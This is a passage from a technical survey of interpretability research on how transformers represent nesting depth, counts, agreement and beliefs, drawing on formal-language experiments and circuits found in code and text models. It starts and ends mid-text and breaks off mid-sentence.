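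Wrong answers do not show that a feature is missing. On brackets of one kind with unlimited depth, a string counts as correct only if the model is right at every position. At 128 pairs and above, the models that failed got between 20% and 33% of strings right. A model that always answered as if the depth returned to zero only at the end would get about 25% right, so the failing models may simply have missed the earlier points where the depth falls to zero. A model with that weakness could still have an accurate feature for "more than three brackets are open".

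## What is found inside small transformers trained on formal languages

Formal languages make it easier to study how a network represents a quantity such as nesting depth, because researchers can compute the true value and compare it with what they find inside the network. At every position of a bracket string, a few lines of code can compute the depth, the list of open brackets, and the innermost open bracket (the stack top). For a sentence from an artificial grammar, they can compute each word's part of speech. Researchers can then check whether a feature follows the true quantity, and whether changing the feature changes the output as the grammar predicts. With ordinary text, nobody has a complete list of the quantities that a model might track.

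### From weights to a program

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, present a method for turning a trained transformer into a short program. Their programming language, D-RASP, has four main operations, which mirror the parts of a transformer:

- `select` gives each earlier position a score.
- `aggregate` applies softmax to the scores and takes a weighted average over positions.
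- `element_wise_op` applies a function at each position separately, as the feed-forward step does.
- `project` converts a result into scores for the next symbol.

A program starts from two variables, the symbol at each position and the position's number. Each coordinate of these variables stands for one symbol or one position, so a person can read it, unlike a coordinate of an activation vector.

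The method first rewrites the whole network as a program. The activation vector at a token is a sum of contributions from different paths through the attention heads, and each path gets its own variable. A network with one layer and one head becomes a 13-line program. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so a one-layer network with four heads takes 56 lines and a four-layer network with four heads takes 16,201,616. The rewriting is exact only if a fixed linear map can replace layer normalisation, the step that rescales each vector to a standard size.

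The second step removes unneeded parts. The team gives each component a gate that can replace its contribution with a constant, then trains the gates to retain as few components as possible while keeping the output close to the original network's. The team prunes groups of lines first, so it never has to write out all 16 million.

Where possible, the third step replaces the remaining learned matrices and functions with simple library primitives, such as "the two symbols are equal" or "the position just before this one". If no primitive works for a matrix, a person can still inspect it, because its rows and columns usually stand for symbols or positions.

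Extraction succeeds if the program agrees with the network on at least 90% of test strings. A single different prediction in a string counts as a disagreement. Because the program is compared with the network's own output, it has to reproduce the network's mistakes too. The team trained the networks on strings of at most 50 symbols but measured agreement on strings of up to 150, and kept the shortest program that passed.

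The 56-line and 16-million-line programs for finding the most frequent symbol, a generalisation of majority, both shrank to three lines. The three-line program averages the symbols so far with equal weights and predicts the one with the largest share.

### A program for bounded nesting

The team also trained a network on one kind of bracket nested up to four deep, with *a* for an opening bracket and *b* for a closing one. At every position, the network predicts which symbols may come next. The method extracted this program:

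```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1     = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1    = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

In the first line, the empty list of scores gives every position the same weight. The variable `a1` therefore holds the shares of a's, b's and the special beginning token. The second line compares these shares. Writing $n_a$, $n_b$ and $n_0$ for the numbers of a's, b's and beginning tokens, the rules are:

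- *a* may come next if $n_a - n_b < 4n_0$.
- *b* may come next if $n_a > n_b$.
- The string may end if $n_a = n_b$.

There is always exactly one beginning token, so its share is the unit of depth. After *aaaa*, the shares of a's, b's and the beginning token are 4/5, 0 and 1/5. The difference between a's and b's is four units, so another *a* is not allowed. After *aaaab*, the shares are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6. The difference is now three units, so another *a* is allowed. The proof that transformers can run C-RASP programs uses the same method, which this transformer learned through ordinary training.

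Huang, Bakalova and colleagues prove that D-RASP programs without the position variable define the same functions as C-RASP, if the programs round their intermediate results and take their weights from a restricted set. The program for nesting does not use positions, so it is essentially a C-RASP program. Many of the extracted operations that do use positions resemble the additions to C-RASP described earlier, such as looking at the previous token.

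The language in this example is regular, but the program works by counting. On strings within the depth limit, its majority rule for *b* gives the same results as a regular condition. The experiment used only strings from the language, so it does not show which description holds for other strings.

Other extracted programs use no counting. For strings of a's, then b's, and so on up to e's, the program is a table of which letters may follow each letter. In the program for copying a string of distinct symbols, one attention step records at each position the symbol before it. A second step finds the earlier position whose recorded symbol matches the current one and outputs the symbol there. This pattern, which interpretability researchers call an induction head, handles a distant dependence by looking up one token.

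### When extraction fails

Extraction worked mainly on networks that generalised to longer strings, meaning they got at least 90% of strings of 101 to 150 symbols right. The table shows results for the best network on each task.

| | Generalised | Program extracted | Did not generalise | Program extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Regular languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

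Extraction may fail because networks that do poorly on long strings behave erratically there, in ways no short program can reproduce. One test used six networks that were almost perfect on strings of up to 50 symbols but much worse on the longest strings. When the program only had to match the networks up to 50 symbols, extraction worked for three of the six. The other three seem to produce correct answers in a more complicated way, or at least in a way that this method cannot simplify.

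A failed extraction does not prove that no short program exists. For brackets nested up to three deep, the network was right on every test string, but extraction failed because no linear map could replace its layer normalisation. Another exception to the link between extraction and generalisation is that two of ten networks trained on three interleaved majority problems yielded programs, although none of the ten generalised.

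Another of the five failures is "the last symbol other than 2 is a 0". Unlike the networks in the 2024 study of length generalisation, the one-layer network here scored 100% on strings of up to 150 symbols, perhaps because long runs of 2's were rare in the test strings. No program was extracted, so it is unclear what the network does.

### Depth, distance and stack top

Probes are a more common way to look inside a network, but a probe can read a quantity that the network does not use. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested this on strings with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep. Their two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, predicted the right closing bracket 98.2% to 100% of the time when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back. A finite automaton would need about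 $10^{13}$ states to track these strings, whereas the largest of these networks has 135,424 parameters.

The team trained probes for depth and for distance, which is how far apart two brackets are in the tree of nested pairs. For depth and distance, the table shows the correlation between the probes' predictions and the true values, and for the stack top, it shows the accuracy of a classifier.

| Quantity | Strings like those in training | Longer strings | Deeper strings |
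|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Distance | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Stack top | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Sharma and colleagues describe all three as strongly decodable, but this overstates the result for distance. Even on strings like those in training, the distance probe's errors were larger than those from always guessing the mean. The evidence for depth is better in four harder versions of the task, which had up to 40 kinds of bracket and a depth of up to 18. In these versions, the depth probe accounted for 71% to 89% of the variance.

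The team then removed the depth direction from the activation vectors, which did not reduce accuracy in the harder versions. Removing the two main distance directions had almost no effect either. At each closing bracket, the second layer puts about 98% or more of its attention on the stack top. When the team blocked this attention by setting that one score to minus infinity, accuracy fell by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random position.

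The network may still use depth. The probes read the vectors after the second layer, and removing a direction there cannot affect an attention step that has already happened. When the team removed the probes' directions from the query and key vectors, which determine the attention scores, attention to the stack top fell by 0.78 to 0.89. The stack top also looked unimportant in the first kind of test, because removing its direction from the activation vectors had much less effect than blocking attention. A plausible reading is that the network uses depth-like information to find the stack top and no longer needs it afterwards.

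With 20 kinds of bracket, the network looks up a single earlier token, whereas the program extracted for one kind of bracket gives all positions equal weight and compares totals. Looking up a single token is closer to the hard-attention idealisation and its star-free languages. "The innermost open bracket is square" is a short and accurate description of what the second layer retrieves.

The result also held in a small experiment with English sentences built from a template, in which a verb had to agree with a subject up to three phrases earlier. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four networks. The fourth also used its first layer to carry the information.

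### Sparse autoencoders on three grammars

Researchers choose in advance which quantities a probe is trained to detect. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns features without that choice, so researchers can use known grammars to test whether it finds the right ones. In an early test, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on Dyck-2, arithmetic expressions and a small English grammar, then trained SAEs on the output of the first layer (*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*).

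Some of the features matched the grammars well. In Dyck-2, one feature fired when the depth exceeded a threshold, for example 11 in data with a mean depth of 8.3. Other features took matching values at the opening and closing brackets of a pair. In the English grammar, there were features for each part of speech.

The arithmetic expressions put each operator before its operands, so a reader has to count how many expressions are still missing. The count starts at one. An operator with two operands raises it by one, an operator with three raises it by two, and a digit lowers it by one. Menon and colleagues found a feature that fired exactly when the count was one. Like majority, this condition is not regular for expressions of unlimited length, but a C-RASP program can check it with a single comparison.

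Finding such features depended heavily on the training set-up. SAEs that keep only the $k$ largest features gave more interpretable results than those with the usual sparsity penalty. When the transformers generated text from the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations, the average share of valid strings for arithmetic ranged from 0% to 99.9%, depending on the settings. For Dyck-2, no combination of settings averaged more than about 50%, so even the better SAEs lost much of the information needed for nesting.

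The features also failed a causal test. The team fixed the arithmetic feature at its largest value, at zero or at the negative of its largest value, and let the transformer complete an expression. When the prompt had four missing expressions, the transformer supplied four in every case. Fixing the feature for adjectives had no visible effect on the English sentences either. Changing one feature may not have been enough because others carried the same information.

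Menon and colleagues then added a term to the SAE's training that rewards features with a predictable effect on the output. In English, the features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs now changed the output as expected, although strong interventions made many sentences ungrammatical. The method found no such features for brackets or arithmetic. The team's explanation is that the new term favours features that act through the feed-forward step, whereas nesting and counting depend on attention.

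Later work traced some of the difficulty to the form of the SAE. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) returned to the same English grammar. A feature in a standard SAE fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, but some parts of speech form clusters that no flat boundary separates from the rest. The paper introduced an SAE whose features respond to the distance from a learned point. Its best features picked out parts of speech without errors, while those of the standard SAEs were less accurate. The experiment did not cover nesting or counting, but it shows that a messy feature language may come from the SAE and not from the transformer.

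### Many networks for one language

Two networks can recognise the same language in different ways, so a finding about one head or weight matrix may not apply to another network. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) made this argument for brackets with bounded nesting in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*. They considered two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the kind and depth of each bracket, and asked what the second layer must do to predict correctly on strings of any length.

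Their answer is a balance condition, which follows from adding matched pairs to a string. Suppose a pair contributes $\mathbf{c}$ to the second layer's sum for its opening bracket and $\mathbf{c}'$ for its closing one, and the rest of the string contributes $\mathbf{v}$. After $\beta$ more pairs of the same kind and depth, layer normalisation turns the sum into

$$\frac{\mathbf{v} + \beta(\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{c}')}{\lVert \mathbf{v} + \beta(\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{c}') \rVert}.$$

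If $\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{c}'$ is not zero, it dominates for large $\beta$, and the influence of $\mathbf{v}$ disappears. But matched pairs do not change which bracket is open, and the network needs $\mathbf{v}$ to identify that bracket, so the two contributions must cancel.

Many attention patterns satisfy this condition. A head may give a matched pair a lot of weight or very little, as long as the two contributions cancel. Even equal attention to all positions satisfies it, and that pattern contains no information about nesting.

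Wen and colleagues also found this variety in practice. They trained two-layer networks with one head on two kinds of bracket nested up to four deep, and every network was at least 97% accurate on strings like those in training. Most attention patterns did not single out the stack top. Across 40 random initialisations, the average squared difference between two networks' patterns was about 2.2, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. This difference fell to 0.24 when the researchers fixed the first layer's output in one form.

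A separate theorem shows that a single weight matrix is not enough to determine what a whole transformer does. Given any two small transformers, one can with high probability turn a large enough random transformer into a close copy of either by pruning it, which means setting some of its weights to zero. The pruning can leave a chosen matrix identical in both copies, even though they compute different functions. The theorem concerns pruned random networks, so it does not show how often a single matrix would be misleading in trained ones.

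Program extraction avoids part of this problem because it examines the whole network. Equal attention looks uninformative by itself, but together with the feed-forward step it forms the readable program for one kind of bracket. In the extraction study, ten networks trained from different seeds to find the most frequent symbol had seven different computation graphs after pruning. All ten gave the same program, since a program does not record which head performs each operation. Programs still varied on other tasks, where seven networks trained to copy distinct symbols gave three programs and nine trained to copy in reverse gave four.

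The two studies also examined different kinds of network. The ordinarily trained networks in the 2023 study did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, and extraction usually fails on networks that do not generalise. When Wen and colleagues added a training penalty for violating the balance condition, accuracy on long strings improved. They note that their results do not contradict work on whole circuits.

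The language may matter as well. The networks that Sharma and colleagues trained also had two layers with one head each, but almost all of them attended to the stack top. With two kinds of bracket and four levels, a network that relies on cancellation must distinguish eight combinations of kind and level. With 20 kinds and ten levels, it must distinguish 200, using vectors with at most 64 coordinates. Looking up one token may then be easier, though neither study tested this. However, one network in the later study did its lookup in the first layer instead of the second.

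### Features whose value is a probability

In a bracket string, the text so far determines the stack, and therefore whether any statement about the stack is true. In other texts, the hidden state remains uncertain. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) studies this case with hidden Markov models. At each step, such a model emits a token and moves to a new hidden state with fixed probabilities. An observer who knows these probabilities but sees only the tokens can maintain a belief, which assigns a probability to each hidden state.

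Let the row vector $\eta$ be the current belief, and let entry $(i,j)$ of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ be the probability of emitting $x$ and moving to state $j$ from state $i$. After token $x$, the new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the probabilities sum to one.

One of the paper's example processes emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its three hidden states are the three places in this cycle, and at first all are equally likely. If the first token is a 1, it was either the fixed 1 or a random bit. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the observer assigns probability 2/3 to the next token being the random bit and 1/3 to it being the fixed 0. If the second token is also a 1, it must have been the random bit, so the next token must be 0.

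Only seven beliefs can occur in this example, so a finite automaton can track them. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) points out that two texts that lead to the same belief give the same probabilities for what comes next. Grouping texts by belief is the probabilistic counterpart of the grouping in the Myhill–Nerode theorem.

A second process, Mess3, also has three hidden states, but infinitely many beliefs about them can occur. These beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3's output and fitted a linear map from the last layer's activations to the correct beliefs. The map's outputs closely reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted it on only 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the texts, the map sent all texts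 to the centre of the triangle.

A third process generates two random bits, then a bit that indicates whether they differ. In this process, different beliefs can give the same next-token probabilities. No single layer represented all 36 beliefs well, but the combined activations of all layers did. Distances between the represented beliefs correlated much more strongly with distances between the true beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) than with differences in next-token probabilities ($R^2 = 0.31$). The network therefore keeps information that matters only for later tokens.

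These processes had at most five hidden states and three tokens, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses the beliefs it represents. The bracket experiments show why that test matters. Good prediction also does not require a linear layout, since a hand-built transformer solves the third process without one. For natural language, beliefs would have more dimensions than the activation vectors, so a model could store them only in compressed form.

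A set of texts is a poor description of a feature whose value is the probability of one hidden state. With a threshold of one half, for instance, the set includes texts with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 and doesn't distinguish between them. For Mess3, moving the threshold can produce uncountably many different sets, but there are only countably many automata, grammars or C-RASP programs, so most of these sets can't be described by any of them.

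A weighted automaton describes such a feature better. It is a finite automaton with a number on each transition. The value of a text is the sum over all paths that read it, where each path contributes the product of its numbers. Matrix multiplication computes this sum. If the initial belief is $\eta_\varnothing$ and $\mathbf{e}_j$ is the column vector that picks out state $j$, the probability of state $j$ after the text $x_1 \dots x_n$ is

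$$\frac{\eta_\varnothing\, T^{(x_1)}\cdots T^{(x_n)}\,\mathbf{e}_j}{\eta_\varnothing\, T^{(x_1)}\cdots T^{(x_n)}\,\mathbf{1}}.$$

The numerator and the denominator are each the value of a weighted automaton. For Mess3, a weighted automaton gives an exact description with three states, whereas an ordinary automaton would need infinitely many.

Context-free grammars have a weighted version too. The inside algorithm computes, for every stretch of a sentence and every grammar symbol, the probability that the symbol produces that stretch. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) cites earlier findings that transformers approximately carry out this algorithm. Replacing addition with "or" and multiplication with "and" turns the algorithm into an ordinary yes-or-no parser. The paper's task is to name the symbol at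 the top of the parse tree, and the yes-or-no version is enough for this if each sentence fits only one answer, but ambiguous sentences need the weights.

Weighted automata can also describe counting. Start with the row vector $(1, 0)$ and multiply it by one matrix for each opening bracket and another for each closing one:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\ \text{for "("}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\ \text{for ")"}.$$

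The second coordinate is then always the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets. A two-state weighted automaton can therefore compute the exact depth at every position in correctly nested text, however deep the nesting goes. Such an automaton can describe a feature whose activation grows with depth, with no need to choose a threshold.

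## Nesting, agreement and counting features in models trained on text and code

Models trained on ordinary text and code also have features for nesting, agreement and counts, and researchers have worked out roughly how some models compute them. The formal language class that fits such a feature often differs from the one its name suggests. Because ordinary text is seldom deeply nested, researchers can rarely tell from the evidence whether a rule holds at any depth or only up to a limit.

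### List depth as an average

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while keeping most of the weights at zero, about 99.9% in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a person can trace how a model does a task. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of parts that could still do the task when all other parts were fixed at their average values. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well.

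In one task, the model has to finish a list with one closing bracket if the list is flat and with two if it is nested. Two closing brackets form a single token, so the model must decide in one step. The circuit works as follows:

1. The embedding of the token `[` sets three coordinates of the activation vector. An attention head in layer 2 combines them into one number that is high at opening brackets.
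2. The same head gives all tokens almost equal attention, so it averages this number over the text so far. It writes the average to another coordinate, which the team calls the nesting depth.
3. A head in layer 4 applies a threshold. The larger the average, the higher this head scores the tokens of the text. These scores compete with an attention sink, a learned constant that absorbs attention weight. If the average is small, the sink takes nearly all the weight and the head adds almost nothing. If the average is large, the head adds a positive value that makes two closing brackets more likely.

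In an invented example, the detector is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the last head responds when the average exceeds 0.1.

| Text (invented) | Opening brackets | Tokens so far | Average | Feature fires | Depth is at least two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 12 | 0.083 | no | no |
| Short nested list | 2 | 12 | 0.167 | yes | yes |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.050 | no | yes |
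| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 16 | 0.125 | yes | no |

If $b$ of the $n$ tokens are opening brackets, the feature fires when $b > 0.1\,n$. It therefore stays off for a flat list with one bracket if the list has at least 10 tokens, and fires for a nested list with two if the list has at most 19. "Nesting depth of at least two" is a correct description for lists of 10 to 19 tokens. The real circuit has different constants, and an attention sink in the averaging head could prevent the errors on very short flat lists by adding a constant to the denominator. The errors on long nested lists would remain whatever the constant, because the average still falls towards zero.

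Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit, and both occurred. An unmatched opening bracket in a code comment made the model close a flat list twice. On very long nested lists, the unpruned model closed only one bracket, and these errors closely followed the value of the averaged coordinate. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. This suggests that they average too, but the evidence is behavioural. The team mapped a sparse model's activations onto a dense model's only for other tasks.

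Like majority, the condition $b > 0.1\,n$ takes a single comparison in C-RASP and is context-free but not regular. The condition "depth at least two" is regular and needs only three states if lists never nest more than two deep. The two conditions are indistinguishable on short lists, but the regular one is wrong on long lists, so the evidence here distinguishes a counting rule from a bounded approximation.

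The circuit, as the team describes it, does not use closing brackets. The feature therefore measures how common opening brackets are in the text so far, which correlates with nesting depth only in texts like those in the task. The team also notes that one part of the circuit takes a different value outside any list, in a flat list and in a nested list. A single threshold would merge two of these three values, so a full description needs either two feature languages or an account of the activation's size.

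### Missing parentheses in older models

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied a related task in seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters: four sizes of GPT-2, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and CodeLlama 7B. Each prompt had a number inside one to four nested open parentheses, and the model had to close them all with a single token. All seven models were always right with one or two parentheses. Most did poorly with three and four, and every GPT-2 model scored 0% with four.

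The team then measured how much each attention head and each feed-forward neuron contributes directly to the scores of the four candidate tokens. A head or neuron counted as accurate at a given depth if it raised the right token's score above the other three in at least 70% of prompts. Only one head in all seven models was accurate at every depth. This head, in a late layer of CodeLlama, was right almost 100% of the time, while the full model averaged 96%.

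No neuron was accurate at more than two depths. Rai and colleagues attribute this to the sign of a neuron's activation, since positive and negative values promote opposite groups of tokens. One CodeLlama neuron averaged −1.04 at depth one and 1.29 at depth four, so it separates these two depths well. But a positive activation raises the scores of both three and four closing parentheses. On these prompts the neuron behaves like a feature for "several parentheses are open", and other parts of the model have to determine how many.

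In some models, multiplying the outputs of the most reliable parts by a factor between 1.1 and 2 raised accuracy from 0% to around 100%. The right information was already present, but less reliable parts outweighed it, so the errors do not show that the models lack features for deeper nesting.

These prompts provide little evidence about the class of any feature. They contain only four nesting depths, and each extra level also makes the prompt longer, so a component that responds to length could be mistaken for one that responds to depth. A list of four fixed patterns is enough to fit the results, so the smallest class consistent with them is the finite languages.

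Averaging would have trouble with such prompts as well. If, again with invented numbers, a prompt has eight tokens plus two for each level of nesting, opening parentheses make up 10%, 17%, 21% and 25% of the tokens at depths one to four. The differences shrink with depth, so deeper levels are harder to tell apart. This would match the pattern of errors, but Rai and colleagues looked only at what reaches the output and did not trace how the models compute depth.

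### What a probe for depth proves

Researchers can also train a probe to read depth directly from the activations. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) fine-tuned the transformer Pythia-160M to report, at each token of a Python function, how many more brackets had opened than closed. A linear classifier could already predict this number at the input layer with 85.9% accuracy, but high accuracy is easier to reach because most code is shallow. Only seven different values occurred in 2,000 chunks of code, and accuracy was up to 55 percentage points lower when every depth counted equally. Jiang therefore draws no conclusion from the absolute accuracy.

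A linear probe can read nesting depth from a network that has not been trained. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, gave strings of brackets to Pythia-1B at 154 points in its training on ordinary text and code. When the weights were still random, a linear probe on layer 2 accounted for 86% of the variance in depth ($R^2$ = 0.864). For the distance back to the last unmatched opening bracket, $R^2$ was only 0.034 before training and rose to 0.684 during training.

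The contrast probably arises because depth is a difference of two counts. Jiang points out that a linear map can read it from any representation that contains those counts. A network with random weights nearly provides these counts. Its attention scores are near zero, so each head averages over the text, and an average of random embeddings still reflects how common each bracket is. The position of the last unmatched bracket depends on the order of the brackets, which averaging discards.

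A successful probe for nesting depth proves that some linear function of the activations matches depth on the texts tested. Since any direction in activation space counts as a feature, it also proves that a feature for depth exists. But an untrained network has such a feature too, so the probe alone does not show that training produced the feature or that the model uses it. Researchers need to compare the model with its untrained version to show that training produced the feature, and intervene on the feature to show that the model uses it.

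Interventions can mislead as well. A common test deletes the probe's direction from the activations and checks whether the model gets worse. Jiang fitted a new probe after each deletion and found that it recovered the original accuracy, because other directions carried the same quantity. Suppose a vector contains a number twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate harms the model only if the model also reads it, but the second coordinate still contains the number either way.

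A better test keeps deleting directions until no new probe works, then compares the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. On bracket strings, deleting 256 of the 768 directions at one layer of the fine-tuned Pythia-160M removed 92% of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 42% for random directions. Even after the targeted deletion, a new probe could partly read the nesting depth.

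Ji and colleagues used interventions to find a circuit of 26 heads and feed-forward layers that completes brackets in Pythia-1B. The first layers encode the tokens and update a record of the open brackets. Heads in layers 7 to 14 read from this record which kind of bracket has to close, and feed-forward layers turn that into a prediction. The team fitted a 24-dimensional subspace to the record, with a slot for each nesting level that encodes whether the level is occupied and by which kind of bracket. Removing this subspace from the outputs of the components that write to it reduced accuracy on closing brackets from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. The model therefore depends on these directions, whether or not the same information also exists elsewhere.

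Jiang probed Pythia-1.4B without fine-tuning it, and the results fit this order of events. The probes predicted depth best from layer 3 of 24, with 73% accuracy against 9% for guessing. They predicted the innermost open bracket best from layer 7, with 86% accuracy against 50% for guessing.

For these interventions, Ji and colleagues used strings with four kinds of bracket, nested up to 16 deep. An exact automaton for that language needs about 5.7 billion states, so a subspace with a slot for each level is a far better description than a regular expression. However, Pythia-1B has only partly learned the task. In most of its errors, it predicts an opening bracket where the test expected a closing one, though an opening bracket was usually legal there. Among the four closing brackets, it ranks the right one first 86% of the time.

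The model chose the right closing bracket six times in seven on test strings nested at most 16 deep. The smallest class that fits this behaviour is bounded nesting, which is star-free. Because no test string went deeper than 16, the results cannot show that the model follows a stronger class of rules. They also don't establish that it tracks nesting exactly to depth 16, since a model that handled shallow nesting well and guessed at the rest could be right just as often.

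### Quotes and variables

Long-range dependencies in code can often be resolved by finding one earlier token. In Python, for example, the quotation mark that closes a string must match the one that opened it. Gao and colleagues traced how a sparse model does this task. One neuron detects opening quotes of either kind, and a second is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A head in layer 10 then attends to the tokens that the first neuron marks and copies the second neuron's value.

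If the text contains one opening quote, the feature is "some earlier token is a double opening quote", a past-only condition that does not depend on the distance to the quote. The rule could be different for a text with several strings in different quotes. As the team describes the head, neither its query nor its key depends on position, so it would average over all the opening quotes. The feature would then depend on which type of opening quote is more common, which puts it in the same classes as majority. Texts with only one string fit both descriptions, so they cannot show which is correct.

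Some evidence suggests that a dense model treats quotes much as a sparse model does. Researchers trained a sparse model together with linear maps between its activations and those of a dense model. They gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quote and shifted its activations as if the quote had been single. The probability that it would close the string with a single quote rose steeply.

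A third circuit tracks whether a variable named `current` holds a set or a string. One head copies the name `current` to the token where the variable gets its value. When the name appears again, a second head uses the copied name to find that token and retrieve the type. A finite automaton needs only a few states to do this for one fixed name and two types. If the mechanism works for any name, the feature performs key lookup, and automata for key lookup quickly become too large to store. The team traced the circuit only for the fixed name, so the small automaton fits everything observed.

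### Agreement between subject and verb

In English, a verb agrees with its subject however many words stand between them, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". Marks and colleagues used SAEs to look for the features behind this. They found circuits of fewer than 250 nodes in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, according to a summary by Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. *RelP* (2025), a paper on a faster way to find circuits, uses the same SAEs for Pythia-70M and three kinds of sentence:

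- The verb is inside a relative clause: "the athlete that the managers like".
- The verb comes after a relative clause: "the athlete that the managers like does".
- The verb comes after a prepositional phrase: "the secretaries near the cars have".

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) trained new SAEs on Pythia-70M and looked for features that affect verb choice across many sentences and verb pairs. They found features for "plural noun", "plural subject of the main clause" and "produce a plural verb". Removing these from a plural subject made the model choose singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject made it choose plural verbs. The corresponding features for the singular worked less well. They conclude that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default, and they report similar results for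 Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Short labels would misdescribe some of these features. One seemed to respond to plural nouns for people, such as "children", rather than to plural nouns in general. The model used another feature to produce plural verbs, but only when other words stood between the subject and the verb. An accurate description of that feature's role is "the subject is plural and is not the last word", which has the form "A and not B". Because the singular is the default, a description of singular subjects also has to use negation.

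Yao and colleagues traced subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B to 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns but weakly to singular nouns, about as weakly as to words that aren't nouns. The head carries this information to the position just before the verb, where the other eight neurons adjust the scores of the verbs. Almost all of the head's contribution lies along a single direction.

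The team measured how strongly the model prefers the correct form of the verb. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages removed 78% of this preference. Replacing them with activations from the same sentence with the other number produced 83% of the shift that a real change of subject causes. The team found the circuit in sentences with a prepositional phrase, but it also worked elsewhere:

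| Between subject and verb | Preference removed | Shift produced |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause about the subject ("that open the door") | 86% | 89% |
| Relative clause with its own subject ("that the man holds") | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Various, in sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

The circuit failed when the researchers put an adverb before the verb, so it does not fully account for agreement across arbitrary distances. The model was 94.8% accurate, and its errors occurred when a noun between the subject and the verb differed in number from the subject.

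Yao and colleagues note that simple Markov models cannot handle agreement, because the distance between subject and verb has no limit. This excludes any rule that looks at a fixed number of preceding words, but it does not exclude finite automata, so agreement may still be a regular pattern.

In all the constructed sentences in the table, the subject is the first noun. A single past-only formula therefore predicts the correct verb:

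$$\Diamond\,(Q_{\text{plural noun}} \wedge \neg\,\Diamond\, Q_{\text{noun}}).$$

The formula is true if an earlier word is a plural noun with no noun before it. For text with several sentences, the formula has to restart at each full stop, which requires the operator "since" and makes the condition star-free. A verb inside a relative clause agrees with a noun after the first one, and a few more automaton states cover that case. A bounded regular pattern therefore fits the observed behaviour, apart from the errors that other nouns cause.

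Subject-verb agreement in full English grammar is regular only if the depth of nesting has a limit. In "the keys that the man that the dogs chase holds are", three subjects come before their verbs, and the verbs follow in reverse order. Matching them is the same problem as matching two kinds of bracket, with "singular" and "plural" as the items on the stack. If there are never more than three unmatched subjects at once, 15 states are enough.

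Researchers would need more deeply nested sentences, with subjects that differ in number, to tell a stack from a small automaton. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews tests that only partly meet this need. Lakretz and colleagues tested five versions of GPT-2 and two of RoBERTa on sentences with one clause inside another. The models were almost perfect on "the keys that the man holds are". Adding three words, as in "the keys that the man near the cabinet holds are", pushed their accuracy on the inner verb below chance. Accuracy below chance points to a systematic error, such as agreement with the wrong noun, rather than guessing.

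Lampinen later gave two versions of the model Chinchilla two example sentences before each question. The smaller one did at least as well as people, and the larger one did better than people on almost all the nested sentences. The earlier failures, like the missing parentheses, are therefore weak evidence about which features a model has. The test sentences nest only a few levels deep, so success on them is weak evidence for an unlimited stack. People also lose track as nesting gets deeper, so training text contains few sentences nested deeply enough for an unlimited rule to help.

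### Counting the characters in a line

In text with a fixed line width, a writer breaks the line when the next word doesn't fit. A language model receives tokens and cannot see the page, so it has to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break and compare the total with the width of earlier lines. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters since the last line break as a position on a curve in a low-dimensional part of activation space. Sparse features divide the curve into sections, and each feature responds to a range of counts.

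A circle gives a simplified picture of such a curve. Put the count $c$ at the point

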